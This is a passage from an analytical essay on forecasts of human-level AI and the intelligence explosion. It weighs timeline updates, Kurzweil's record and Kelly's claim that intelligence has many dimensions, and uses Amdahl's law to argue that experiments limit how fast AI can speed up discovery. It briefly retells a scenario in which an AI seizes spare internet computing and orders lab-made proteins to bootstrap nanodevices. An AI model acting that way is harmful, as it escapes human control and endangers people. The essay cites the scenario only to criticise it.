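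The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The biggest revision followed METR's November report on Anthropic, which estimated that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration that large by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, in 2027 unless companies deliberately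 slow down. Lifland's own central date had been about 2030.

Other experts made similar admissions that month. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some of them thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

One surprise doesn't refute a model that gave it a 4 per cent chance, but a rival model that gave it a 40 per cent chance should now get ten times as much weight, relative to the first, as it did before. The surprise is also only as reliable as METR's estimate, which outsiders can't check properly. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

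Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the revisions went in the right direction, but he worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also thought forecasters should have revised months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress. If so, part of the sudden change in November was people catching up with old evidence.

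In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the charts behind many of these forecasts, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the tasks models complete in real research are much shorter than test results suggest. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of such tasks at OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario. His data have the advantage of coming from real work rather than tests with clear-cut answers, but they include little from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up.

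### A right date with the wrong reasoning

If human-level AI arrived in 2029, Kurzweil would deserve credit for the date, but much less for the argument that led him to it.

In his 1999 book, Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 scanners would reveal the brain's circuits, researchers would begin to understand the algorithms those circuits use, and engineers would apply the results to artificial neural networks. A process modelled on evolution would determine the networks' wiring. He was right that neural networks would become the main approach to AI, but engineers designed large language models without needing brain scans.

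The hardware argument also went wrong. Kurzweil based it on what a single inexpensive computer could do, and such machines fell well short of his figures. AI companies made up the shortfall by spending billions of dollars on data centres full of chips. Goertzel's looser reading of the forecast, which requires only enough computing power, has held up much better than the route Kurzweil predicted.

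A forecaster could also pick a good date by luck. If the 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI in Armstrong and Sotala's database were spread evenly over a century, about 7 per cent of them, or six or seven, would fall within three years of any given year. Kurzweil's case is stronger because he published a method and kept to his date when most experts disagreed. Still, people are now paying attention to his forecast partly because it looks good, and they have mostly forgotten the forecasters who chose 1995.

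That Kurzweil's 2029 prediction looks right does not show that the same method works for the 2045 singularity. He expects that by 2045 people will merge with machines and live as long as they want, which depends on biology and on understanding the brain. His dates in medicine have slipped, and language models do not test his timetable for the brain.

### Predictions of slow progress

Sceptics can be wrong about dates too, but their mistakes are easier to miss. Brooks (2020), a sceptic, holds himself accountable in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* by marking his own predictions about technology. He wrote them down in 2018 in a few fixed forms, including "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date and "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. Each year he marks those whose outcomes are known.

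A "no earlier than 2030" prediction is right whether the event comes in 2031 or never. The safest strategy for a sceptic is therefore to name a date so soon that hardly anyone expects the event by then, much as Caplan got his perfect score by taking the other side of bad bets. Counting hits rewards this. A better method asks for probabilities and applies the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't):

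(p − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose a sceptic gives an event a 1 per cent chance and an enthusiast gives it 30 per cent. If it doesn't happen, the sceptic scores 0.0001 and the enthusiast 0.09. If it does, the sceptic scores 0.98 and the enthusiast 0.49. The sceptic's lead when the event doesn't happen is much smaller than the enthusiast's lead when it does, so being right about many non-events does not justify extreme confidence about a major event.

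In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. Experts had earlier given their odds that AI would solve one of these problems by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Anyone who gave low odds did badly, but someone who gave high odds while expecting the proof in the late 2030s would score well despite being wrong by more than a decade. To catch such errors, surveys need to ask about several dates, including early ones.

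By the same standard, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision was wrong to predict slower progress, if METR's estimate is right. The group moved its dates back partly because it expected AI to help less with research, and within a year AI was helping much more than the group had expected. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues more broadly that sceptics have repeatedly been wrong about what AI would be able to do. Some have been, but a list of their failures should be checked for cherry-picking, just as a list of Kurzweil's should.

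Longer-range sceptical predictions are harder to score. Allen and Greaves doubted that a singularity would come by 2045, which can't be checked yet. Since their complexity brake has not held AI back so far, they may prove right about the date for the wrong reason, like Kurzweil. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the *AI 2027* scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", which is too vague to score.

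Naam's criticism will be easier to test. He notes that influential forecasts predict AI will complete tasks in 2027 that would take a person years, and he expects AI's performance on real work to remain far behind that. OpenAI and Google could settle the question by continuing to publish their internal figures. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a superhuman AI researcher exists, because the definition depends on which staff a company would be willing to lose.

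## Whether "smarter than human" is a single scale that machines can climb

A forecaster can define a superhuman AI researcher by the staff a company would give up to have it, because the definition covers only one job. But the argument for a singularity usually assumes a machine that is smarter than people overall and can build an even smarter one. Kelly doubts that being smart is enough to let a mind build a better one, and he denies that anyone can rank minds from less to more intelligent.

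### Minds that can make greater minds

In his 2006 essay for The Technium, Kelly pointed out that a chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant but still can't make a mind smarter than a chimpanzee. He distinguished three types of mind:

- A Type 1 mind can imagine another kind of intelligence but cannot make one, not even a copy of itself.
- A Type 2 mind can copy itself but cannot make anything substantially smarter.
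- A Type 3 mind can make a smarter mind, which can make a smarter one again.

Only a Type 3 mind can start an intelligence explosion. Good took for granted that people can build the first machine in such a series, and Kelly replied that this "remains an assumption".

In another Technium essay, *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, he added that the series might start and then get stuck. He compared levels of intelligence to unevenly spaced rungs on a ladder, where a mind might build a smarter successor that cannot reach the next rung.

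The series can also fizzle out when every machine in it succeeds. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50 per cent more capable, the next gain is 25 per cent, then 12.5 per cent, and so on. The total improvement is

1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × … ≈ 2.38

so no machine ever reaches two and a half times the ability of the first. If every gain were 50 per cent, the tenth successor would be about 58 times as capable. All the machines in both series are Type 3 minds, so an explosion also depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which Kelly's types leave open.

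After conversations with the writer George Dyson, Kelly described one more type of mind, one that cannot design a greater mind but can create a platform on which one emerges. They were thinking of the web and Google. The description fits language models better, since engineers design the training process and then find out what the resulting model can do. If training is enough, people don't have to be clever enough to design a greater mind. Kelly noted that later generations of machines could use the same indirect method. METR's estimate that AI has sped up research at Anthropic suggests that machines already help make better machines, although people still work alongside them.

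### Kelly's counter-claims of 2017

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly listed five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI and answered each with a counter-claim. Four of the counter-claims are about whether a superintelligence could exist, and the other, that intelligence is only one factor in progress, is about what it could achieve.

| Subject | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
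| Dimensions | Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and no single measure covers them all | "Smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept |
| Generality | Human minds evolved to survive on this planet, and no design can be best at everything | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either |
| Cost | Real computers have limited time and memory, and the material they run on affects how they think | Human-like thought needs something like human tissue, which would be too expensive to build |
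| Limits | Every known physical quantity is finite, and intelligence is probably no exception | Intelligence cannot grow for ever, and its limit may not be far above people |

### Many abilities without a common scale

Kelly's evidence that intelligence has many dimensions comes mostly from animals. No existing measure ranks a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Machines' abilities are just as uneven. A search engine stores billions of pages, yet nobody calls it a superhuman AI, because people do many other things better.

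Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a similar view. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Anyone can invent a formula that gives every mind a score, but an equally reasonable formula would give different scores. They also point out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if there is a scale to measure it on.

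AI companies run into this problem too, as when GPT-4.5 beat o3 at predicting text but scored lower on Anthropic's index.

Kelly's premise is sound, then, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. The table gives invented scores out of ten for two minds.

| Ability | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 | 9 |
| Programming | 5 | 8 |
| Recall of research papers | 4 | 10 |
| Handling objects | 9 | 1 |

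Which mind is smarter overall depends on how the abilities are weighted. If the first three count equally, the person scores higher when handling objects makes up more than a third of the total, and the machine scores higher when it makes up less. But the machine will do better at any job that depends only on mathematics, programming and recall, however they are weighted, and much of AI research is work of this kind. Good defined his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, but his argument requires only that it be better at designing machines.

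Comparing minds one ability at a time also gives "smarter than human" a usable meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, defines superintelligence as greatly outperforming people "in virtually all domains of interest", which requires no overall score. When Kelly predicted in his 2017 essay that "no one entity will do all we do better", he was denying that a superintelligence will exist. He may be right, but his prediction makes sense only if "superintelligence" has a meaning.

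Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from brains. They don't think these advantages show that AI lacks general intelligence. A program may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof of stupidity.

### Trade-offs, tissue and limits

Kelly expects people to keep some advantages over machines because of trade-offs between breadth and performance. He compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably but none very well, so specialised tools will always beat it.

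But trade-offs are strict only when resources are fixed. A new phone can be faster than an old one and take better pictures, because its makers had better parts. A human brain must fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can use millions of times as much power. The comparison with specialists also doesn't show that people will stay ahead of machines. If Kelly is right that people are specialised for survival on this planet, they are not specialists in algebra or chip design. A general-purpose machine could lose to a dedicated program in each of these fields and still beat every person in all of them.

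Goertzel also thinks human minds are a poor standard for general intelligence, but he sees this as a reason to expect more from machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote his view that AGI is "not intrinsically tied to any particular characteristics of human beings". He shares Kelly's doubts about ranking, writing that it is difficult to place all possible systems in a simple hierarchy. If people are far from maximally general, as this view implies, there is plenty of room for machines to handle a wider range of problems.

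Other futurists think human intelligence is already universal. Lifeboat Foundation's *Kinds of Minds* argues this but grants that our motives and many of our senses are specific to running a human body. If human intelligence is universal, a person with enough time and paper could in principle follow any reasoning a machine could. Minds would then differ mainly in speed and memory, which can be measured on a scale. Kelly, by contrast, said in Every's *Transcript*, an interview with the podcaster Dan Shipper, that he suspects there are many kinds of intelligence.

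Kelly's practical objection is to the phrase "enough time". As he states it, the Church-Turing thesis is that all computation is equivalent given infinite time and memory. No real computer has either, so the same process may run at very different speeds on different hardware. Kelly infers that only wet tissue much like a brain could think in a very human way at a useful speed. He adds that the closer engineers came to building such tissue, the more sense it would make to have a baby instead, which takes nine months.

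Kelly is right that hardware affects speed, but silicon might be faster than tissue, and he gives no evidence that human-like thought needs tissue. The baby also needs about twenty years of upbringing, whereas a company can copy a trained program immediately. Moreover, the argument applies only to machines that think like people. It would be a problem for anyone who hopes to upload a mind, but it doesn't rule out a machine that thinks differently and designs better machines. Kelly himself considers thinking differently AI's main asset.

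Kelly argues that reason is probably finite because temperature, space, time and speed all are, though physicists don't know whether space is finite. He then asks what evidence there is that the limit "is not us". Humans are not the limit for every ability, since squirrels and search engines, his own examples, surpass human memory. A finite limit rules out only infinite improvement, which neither Good's argument nor Kurzweil's requires. An intelligence explosion could still happen if the limit were a thousand times human ability.

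### Loosemore and Goertzel's case for an explosion

Loosemore and Goertzel answered several objections of this kind in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), six years before Kelly's essay. The futurist Anders Sandberg had asked the Extropians' email list what would limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. His candidates included investment, software complexity, hardware and the speed of light.

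Loosemore and Goertzel set one precondition for an intelligence explosion: an AGI able to understand its own design, which would rule out a machine that could only do housework. The explosion would start on the day a sufficiently skilled AGI "turns up for work" at an AGI laboratory. They admitted that no precise measure of general intelligence extends beyond the human range, but thought common sense was enough. They defined the explosion as the rise of AI to something like 100 or 1,000 times the human level, as far above people as people are above mice or cockroaches. Kelly would object to this comparison because it assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, an idea he rejects.

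Their main arguments, however, depend on speed and copying, which are easy to measure. Signals in the brain are slow, with perhaps one exchange every millisecond, and they considered a thousandfold speed-up from electronic parts conservative. If the software proved too complicated to improve, the machine could move to faster hardware instead. Human experts have to train from scratch in every generation, but one AI that had mastered a field could be copied to create a community of experts, limited only by the number of computers available.

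Kelly's objection about dimensions does not apply to minds that differ only in speed. A mind identical to a human one but a thousand times faster has the same mix of strengths and weaknesses. It does at least as well as the original at any purely mental task with a deadline, so the two can be ranked without weighing one ability against another. Kelly's list of possible minds begins with one like a human mind, "just faster in answering", which he calls the easiest to imagine.

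It is less clear how much speed alone could achieve, since a chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would still not learn algebra. Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledged that deeper thinking is harder to engineer than faster thinking and may have limits that nobody understands. For example, working memory might need a connection between every pair of items. Ten items would then need 45 connections, while a hundred would need 4,950, or 110 times as many. They expected speed could increase by several orders of magnitude before such limits mattered.

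They also defined an explosion so broadly that it is easier to predict. They would accept a climb to 1,000 times the human level as an explosion "of sorts" even if it took a century. That is about ten doublings, or one per decade, far slower than the yearly doubling of computing power that Kurzweil assumes. Max More, who doubts an overnight transformation, could accept an explosion that slow.

Loosemore and Goertzel warn in their paper that too many factors interact for anyone to reach a reliable conclusion, yet they end by saying that the step from a self-understanding AGI to an explosion should not be in serious doubt. The warning is better supported, because they give good reasons to think that no known limit lies just above the human level but can't show how much each improvement would help with the next.

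### Alien minds and the elements of thought

Kelly has held to his alternative for many years. In a passage that Battelle Media (2008) reprinted, he predicted a "biosphere of minds", a kind of rainforest with many types of intelligence. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) developed this into the claim that the most important thing about thinking machines is that they will think differently. In 2017 he proposed imagining an intelligence explosion as a burst of new varieties, like the Cambrian explosion of animal life, rather than a nuclear one.

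Kelly argued that this variety had begun to arrive in *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, a memo he wrote in November 2024 and published on The Technium in 2025. He wrote that people should speak of AIs in the plural because language models and the systems that drive cars are already different species, and none of them thinks like a person. He also argued that people had time to adapt, partly because intelligence was not increasing exponentially.

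We can infer little about how soon a singularity might come from the fact that there are many kinds of AI. Even in a world with thousands of specialised systems, one kind could quickly surpass people at AI research.

A month later, in The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025), Kelly suggested that intelligence is a compound of simpler elements, most of them still unknown. He compared researchers today to the pioneers of electricity, who could use it long before they understood it. Chemists thought water was an element until they used electricity to split it. Kelly had ChatGPT draw up a table of 49 candidate elements of thought, sorted into families such as perception and reasoning. He called it a prototype and suspected that many of the elements were not distinct.

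The table is weak evidence, since a language model compiled it largely from what people had already written about the mind. The comparison with chemistry also doesn't rule out a scale. Water is a compound, but a lake contains more of it than a bucket. If most of the elements are unknown, it is too early to predict that no machine will ever combine them better than people do.

Kelly came closer to a test for smarter-than-human machines in The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), which divides human-like intelligence into reasoning from knowledge, a sense of how the physical world behaves, and continuous learning. He wrote that language models already greatly exceed people in the first, but not in the other two. This fits his view that intelligence has many dimensions, but it also implies, perhaps unintentionally, that a machine that surpassed people in all three modes would be smarter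 than human by his own standard.

### Many minds working together

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, agree with Kelly that intelligence has many dimensions but emphasise cooperation more than variety. They argue that the usual picture of the singularity as one giant self-improving mind is almost certainly wrong. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could plan for. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the whole system did for the economy.

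They find something similar inside single AI models. In an earlier study, two of them and their colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning resembled a debate among people with different perspectives who questioned and checked one another. After priming and amplifying this debate, the researchers concluded that it explained the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, and other models did it more when their training rewarded only correct answers.

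Evans and colleagues expect AI agents to split into copies, divide up a problem and combine the results, with people working among them. But this doesn't make an intelligence explosion less likely. They say one is already under way, whereas Kelly wants to replace the idea. Loosemore and Goertzel's community of copied experts is also a society of minds, and it is one of their main reasons to expect an explosion, along with faster hardware.

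The evidence from the two models is also ambiguous. All the voices in the debate come from one network, which one company can train and run as a unit, so the finding is compatible with a single powerful system that reasons by arguing. The historical argument is a better reason to expect many minds, though it depends on a few past transitions. Copies of an AI may also cooperate in ways that people never could, because they start with the same knowledge and goals. Whether one system or many hold power matters a great deal for politics and safety, but either arrangement could be far more capable than unaided people.

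Like Kelly, Evans and colleagues find it hard to avoid the language of a scale. They deny that intelligence is a single quantity, but describe the Sumerian accounting system as "functionally more intelligent" than its scribe. This is reasonable if they mean that the system could do things the scribe could not, because a comparison can be useful without a universal ranking.

### Kelly's positions of 2008 and 2017

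Kelly's statements need the same charitable reading. In his 2008 post on thinkism for The Technium, he saw nothing in the universe or in human minds that would prevent people from making a machine as smart as themselves, and "probably (but not as surely)" a smarter one. He then imagined people recognizing a "no-kidding smarter-than-human AI" on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday. In 2017, he called the concept of being smarter than humans meaningless.

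Taken literally, the two statements can't be reconciled, because a meaningless statement can't be probably true. Kelly was already arguing for a biosphere of minds in December 2008, so he didn't simply discover the many dimensions of intelligence in the time between them. In the same 2008 passage, he also thought people could probably make bigger and faster minds. His essay on the landscape of intelligences rejects a linear scale but refers throughout to greater minds. Even the 2017 essay's list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which then creates a still greater one.

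The two positions are consistent if "smarter" means better at most of the mental work people care about. Kelly thought in 2008 that such a machine was possible, and in 2017 he could still deny that any single number measures its lead or that it would surpass people at everything. On this reading, however, his first counter-claim amounts to advice to specify which abilities a comparison covers. That is good advice, but it does not count against an intelligence explosion. His argument that thinking alone cannot solve most problems is unaffected, since he first made it about a machine he assumed to be smarter than any person.

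## Whether intelligence alone can speed up discovery

In a 2008 post on The Technium titled "Thinkism", Kelly attacked the belief that a person or machine can solve a problem just by thinking about it smartly enough, which he called "thinkism". He had found this belief in an essay by advocates of the singularity, who wrote that even humans could probably solve certain difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it".

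In the scenario he attacked, an AI smarter than people takes over all the spare computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it works out how to design artificial proteins that fold into any shape. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make short protein chains, and a courier delivers them two days later, with no time allowed for a failed batch. Mixed together, the proteins assemble themselves into a tiny sound-controlled device, which builds more advanced devices, and so on.

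Kelly objected that nobody can learn how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about the existing literature. Researchers also need experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because a smarter experimenter can't make a cell's metabolism run faster. He made the same point about nuclear fusion, which he said no AI could master in a day by thinking about past experiments. Computer models help, but researchers have to test them against the systems they model, at the speed those systems run. Kelly still expected a superhuman AI to speed up discovery, perhaps a great deal, and to ask questions no person would ask, though he considered thinking "only part of science; maybe even a small part".

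### Amdahl's law

How much it matters that thinking is only a part depends on the size of the part. Computer engineers have a formula for this, named after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the portion of a program that can use them. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then for the whole job

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

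A 100-week research project might involve 60 weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of laboratory work. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the 60 weeks shrink to about ten hours. The laboratory work still takes 40 weeks, so the project runs only about 2.5 times faster. If 99 of the 100 weeks had been thinking, it would run about 91 times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking instant |
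|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When thinking is 60 per cent of the work, it makes little difference to the total time whether a machine thinks ten times or a million times faster than people. Two people could agree about how capable a future AI will be and still disagree widely about what it will achieve, because they assume different values for the share of the work that is thinking. Kelly gave no figure for this share, and no single figure would do, since thinking is nearly all of the work in proving a theorem but much less of it in testing a drug.

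The formula also applies only if laboratory work stays as slow as before. If an AI made this work r times faster as well, the speed-up would be 1/((1 − p)/r + p/s). With p at 60 per cent, s at 1,000 and r at 10, the project would run about 25 times faster instead of 2.5. The better replies to Kelly are mostly about how much AI could speed up the laboratory work.

### Faster experiments

The most detailed reply, the essay *Think Twice* (2013), lists four ways to speed up experimental work: run each experiment faster, get more out of it, run many at once, and choose better ones. Its example of running many at once is a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds together, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. If one test took a day, testing the compounds one at a time would take more than four years. The author imagines warehouses full of such machines.

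Running many tests at once works when the tests don't depend on one another. But a mouse lives for two or three years, so testing whether a drug lengthens its life takes about that long, whether the experiment uses ten mice or ten million. If each drug builds on what the last one showed, five rounds take more than a decade. Choosing better drugs to test might reduce five rounds to two, but at least one is always needed, and in people a single round lasts decades. Researchers could look for an early sign of slower ageing instead, but they would first have to check that sign against how long people live.

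*Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might choose its experiments better, learning from ten what a lesser one learns from a thousand. Part of the evidence is historical. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded one flew in 1783. Lenses were widespread by about 1280, but nobody saw a cell until 1665. In such cases people had the materials but lacked the idea. However, these examples are all discoveries that came late. Others came almost as soon as the instrument did. Galileo saw the moons of Jupiter in 1610, less than two years after the telescope appeared in the Netherlands.

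The essay also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information. The author infers that scientific breakthroughs may need less data than people assume. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, so they only had to distinguish him from other faces they remembered. Somebody who had never seen a portrait of him would see only a grey smudge. People can learn a lot from a little new data only when somebody has already gathered a lot of relevant data.

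The Second World War is a better example for the essay's case. The essay's rough estimate is that innovation ran at three to four times its pre-war rate, with radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers arriving within six years. That estimate is generous, because several of these were well under way before 1939. Much of the wartime speed also came from building things. At its height the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom built and ran its plants. Money and labour can evidently shorten the physical part of research, but a threefold or fourfold gain is closer to what Kelly expects than to an overnight transformation.

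Simulation could matter more than any of this, because it turns laboratory work into computing. Once experiments have confirmed part of a model, a machine can run that part far faster than the real process. When Kelly republished the post in The Technium, a reader similarly argued that experimenting on "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, is itself a kind of thinking, though it won't cover everything.

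Engineers already design bridges by simulation because the relevant physics is known. Nobody understands the biology of ageing well enough to simulate it, and learning it requires the experiments that a simulation would replace. *Think Twice* accepts that people will still need physical experiments to verify models, so it differs from Kelly over how many experiments are needed and how long they will take.

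### Mathematics and theoretical physics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI has advanced there as fast as Kelly's opponents would expect. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Levent Alpoge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, in about six weeks. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library reportedly certified it a day later.

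Two days later, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Roughly, VP contains the polynomials that a computer can evaluate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a wider class of polynomials with compact descriptions. The proofs show that some polynomials in VNP cannot be evaluated that quickly.

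These results refute Kelly's broad claim that intelligence alone doesn't solve problems, but not his examples, which were all physical. Even in mathematics, some work remains slow if a discovery isn't complete until people understand it. The Riemann proof arrived without a human-readable paper. Luke Sernau and collaborators have rewritten the proof to be about 220 times shorter, but it still runs to about 76,000 lines, and readable explanations are only now beginning to appear.

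In the same month, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works at OpenAI, used the company's Astra model to write an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. The theory reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies and a standard formula for the entropy of black holes. Physicists still dispute it. A proof checker could confirm that its conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not that the universe obeys those assumptions.

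Kelly overstated the case when he wrote that without a particle collider, even vastly smarter physicists would "know nothing new". NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that the physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build a toolkit that computed 30 complex integrals in particle physics, 15 of which nobody had calculated before. Within three months he had 36 manuscripts in 18 fields. He found that Claude's results were often correct but unremarkable until an expert stepped in, and he thinks real progress still depends on data that somebody has to gather and check. So theorists can learn new things from existing physics, but they can't tell by thought alone which of two consistent theories is true.

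### Proteins and medicines

The protein step in the scenario Kelly mocked has largely come true. Determining one protein's structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, according to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024). AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has produced 200 million predicted structures that anyone can look up for free.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over some fifty years. At $100,000 each, they would have cost roughly $17 billion to determine. Kelly is right that the intelligence would have been useless without those experiments. But he also thought that no machine could get far on such a problem by studying what people already knew, and here the existing data turned out to be enough, though nobody could have been sure of that in advance. For ageing, Kelly thought in 2008 that the data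 were nowhere near enough, and his critics can't show that they are enough now.

AI can design new proteins too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Ordering by post has also become easier. In March 2026 the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks launched a service in which a scientist describes an experiment in plain language, an AI agent quotes a price and Ginkgo's automated laboratory does the work, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. A company can now buy two steps that sounded fantastic in 2008. The self-assembling device that was supposed to follow has not appeared, and the scenario omitted how the AI would get it to work at the first attempt.

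Drug companies have so far found AI most useful away from the laboratory bench. R&D World describes a survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and only 1 per cent in the "wet lab", where people handle cells and chemicals.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses two AI systems that review literature, propose hypotheses and interpret data. They did work in hours that normally takes a team weeks or months, and one of them, Robin, identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. If such work takes three months and the drug needs ten years to get from idea to approval, doing the work instantly would shorten the whole process by 2.5 per cent.

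A machine could help much more by choosing drugs that work. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If better choices raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, although no trial would finish sooner. Amdahl's law leaves out this gain because it measures only how fast a project runs, not whether it was worth running.

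### What scientists report

Surveys of working scientists fit Kelly's picture fairly well. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For somebody who works 45 hours a week, that allows about 18 per cent more work in the same time. But the scientists also reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and that they spent substantial time checking AI output.

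If ideas now arrive faster than laboratories can test them, one would expect a growing backlog. Codreanu and colleagues likewise conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and validation. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

Having more untested ideas can help a laboratory, since it can pick better ones from a hundred than from five. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on a Google system for generating hypotheses, said that the constraint was shifting from running experiments to choosing which to run. If she is right, thinking is part of what limits the pace of discovery.

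Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) comes closest to estimating p for each field. The company analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and interviewed 528 scientists. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the main results. Scientists in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical tasks. Anthropic's economic model predicts that if AI did all the other tasks, output would be three to four times as high in those fields and 15 to 16 times as high in some computational fields. If present AI were widely adopted, the model predicts that output would be about twice as high in computing and statistics and 1.4 times as high in chemistry.

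If physical work takes up 40 per cent of a project's time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2.5 times, which is less than Anthropic's figure of three to four times. The difference probably arises because the model holds the research budget constant, so money saved on thinking can pay for more laboratory work. Laboratories would then finish more projects, but each would still take as long as its experiments require.

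The 40 per cent also measures scientists' working hours, whereas Kelly's argument is about elapsed time. A biologist who spends an hour setting up a cell culture and then waits three weeks for it to grow has done only one hour of physical work. In the slowest fields, therefore, thinking could save a share of elapsed time that may be well below 60 per cent.

The number of papers published is a poor measure of discovery. According to Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, a study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrinks by nearly 5 per cent. Productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may not account for all the extra papers.

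Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98 per cent of their survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the scientists they studied had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, and reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages.

### Economies and institutions

Max More had extended the objection beyond the laboratory ten years before Kelly's post. He argued that a superintelligence would still need materials, money and cooperation from people and companies that work at their usual speed. Because of these economic, social and psychological constraints, he expected a surge of progress rather than a sudden break. Factory electrification is a good precedent. American manufacturers could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after they had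 rebuilt their factories around the motors.

Vinge never fully answered More. In an email to the Extropians' list, Finney (1998) quoted Hanson's complaint that Vinge had simply referred More to a reply Vinge had written to Nick Bostrom about devices that run simulations at high speed. Fast simulation is a fair answer to doubts that a machine could design a better factory quickly, but More questioned whether anyone would finance, permit and build it quickly.

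Institutions can move quickly when they have a strong enough reason. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Vaccine development normally takes years, so governments and companies had removed most of the usual delay. Testing and production still took up nearly all of the eleven months, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than a week.

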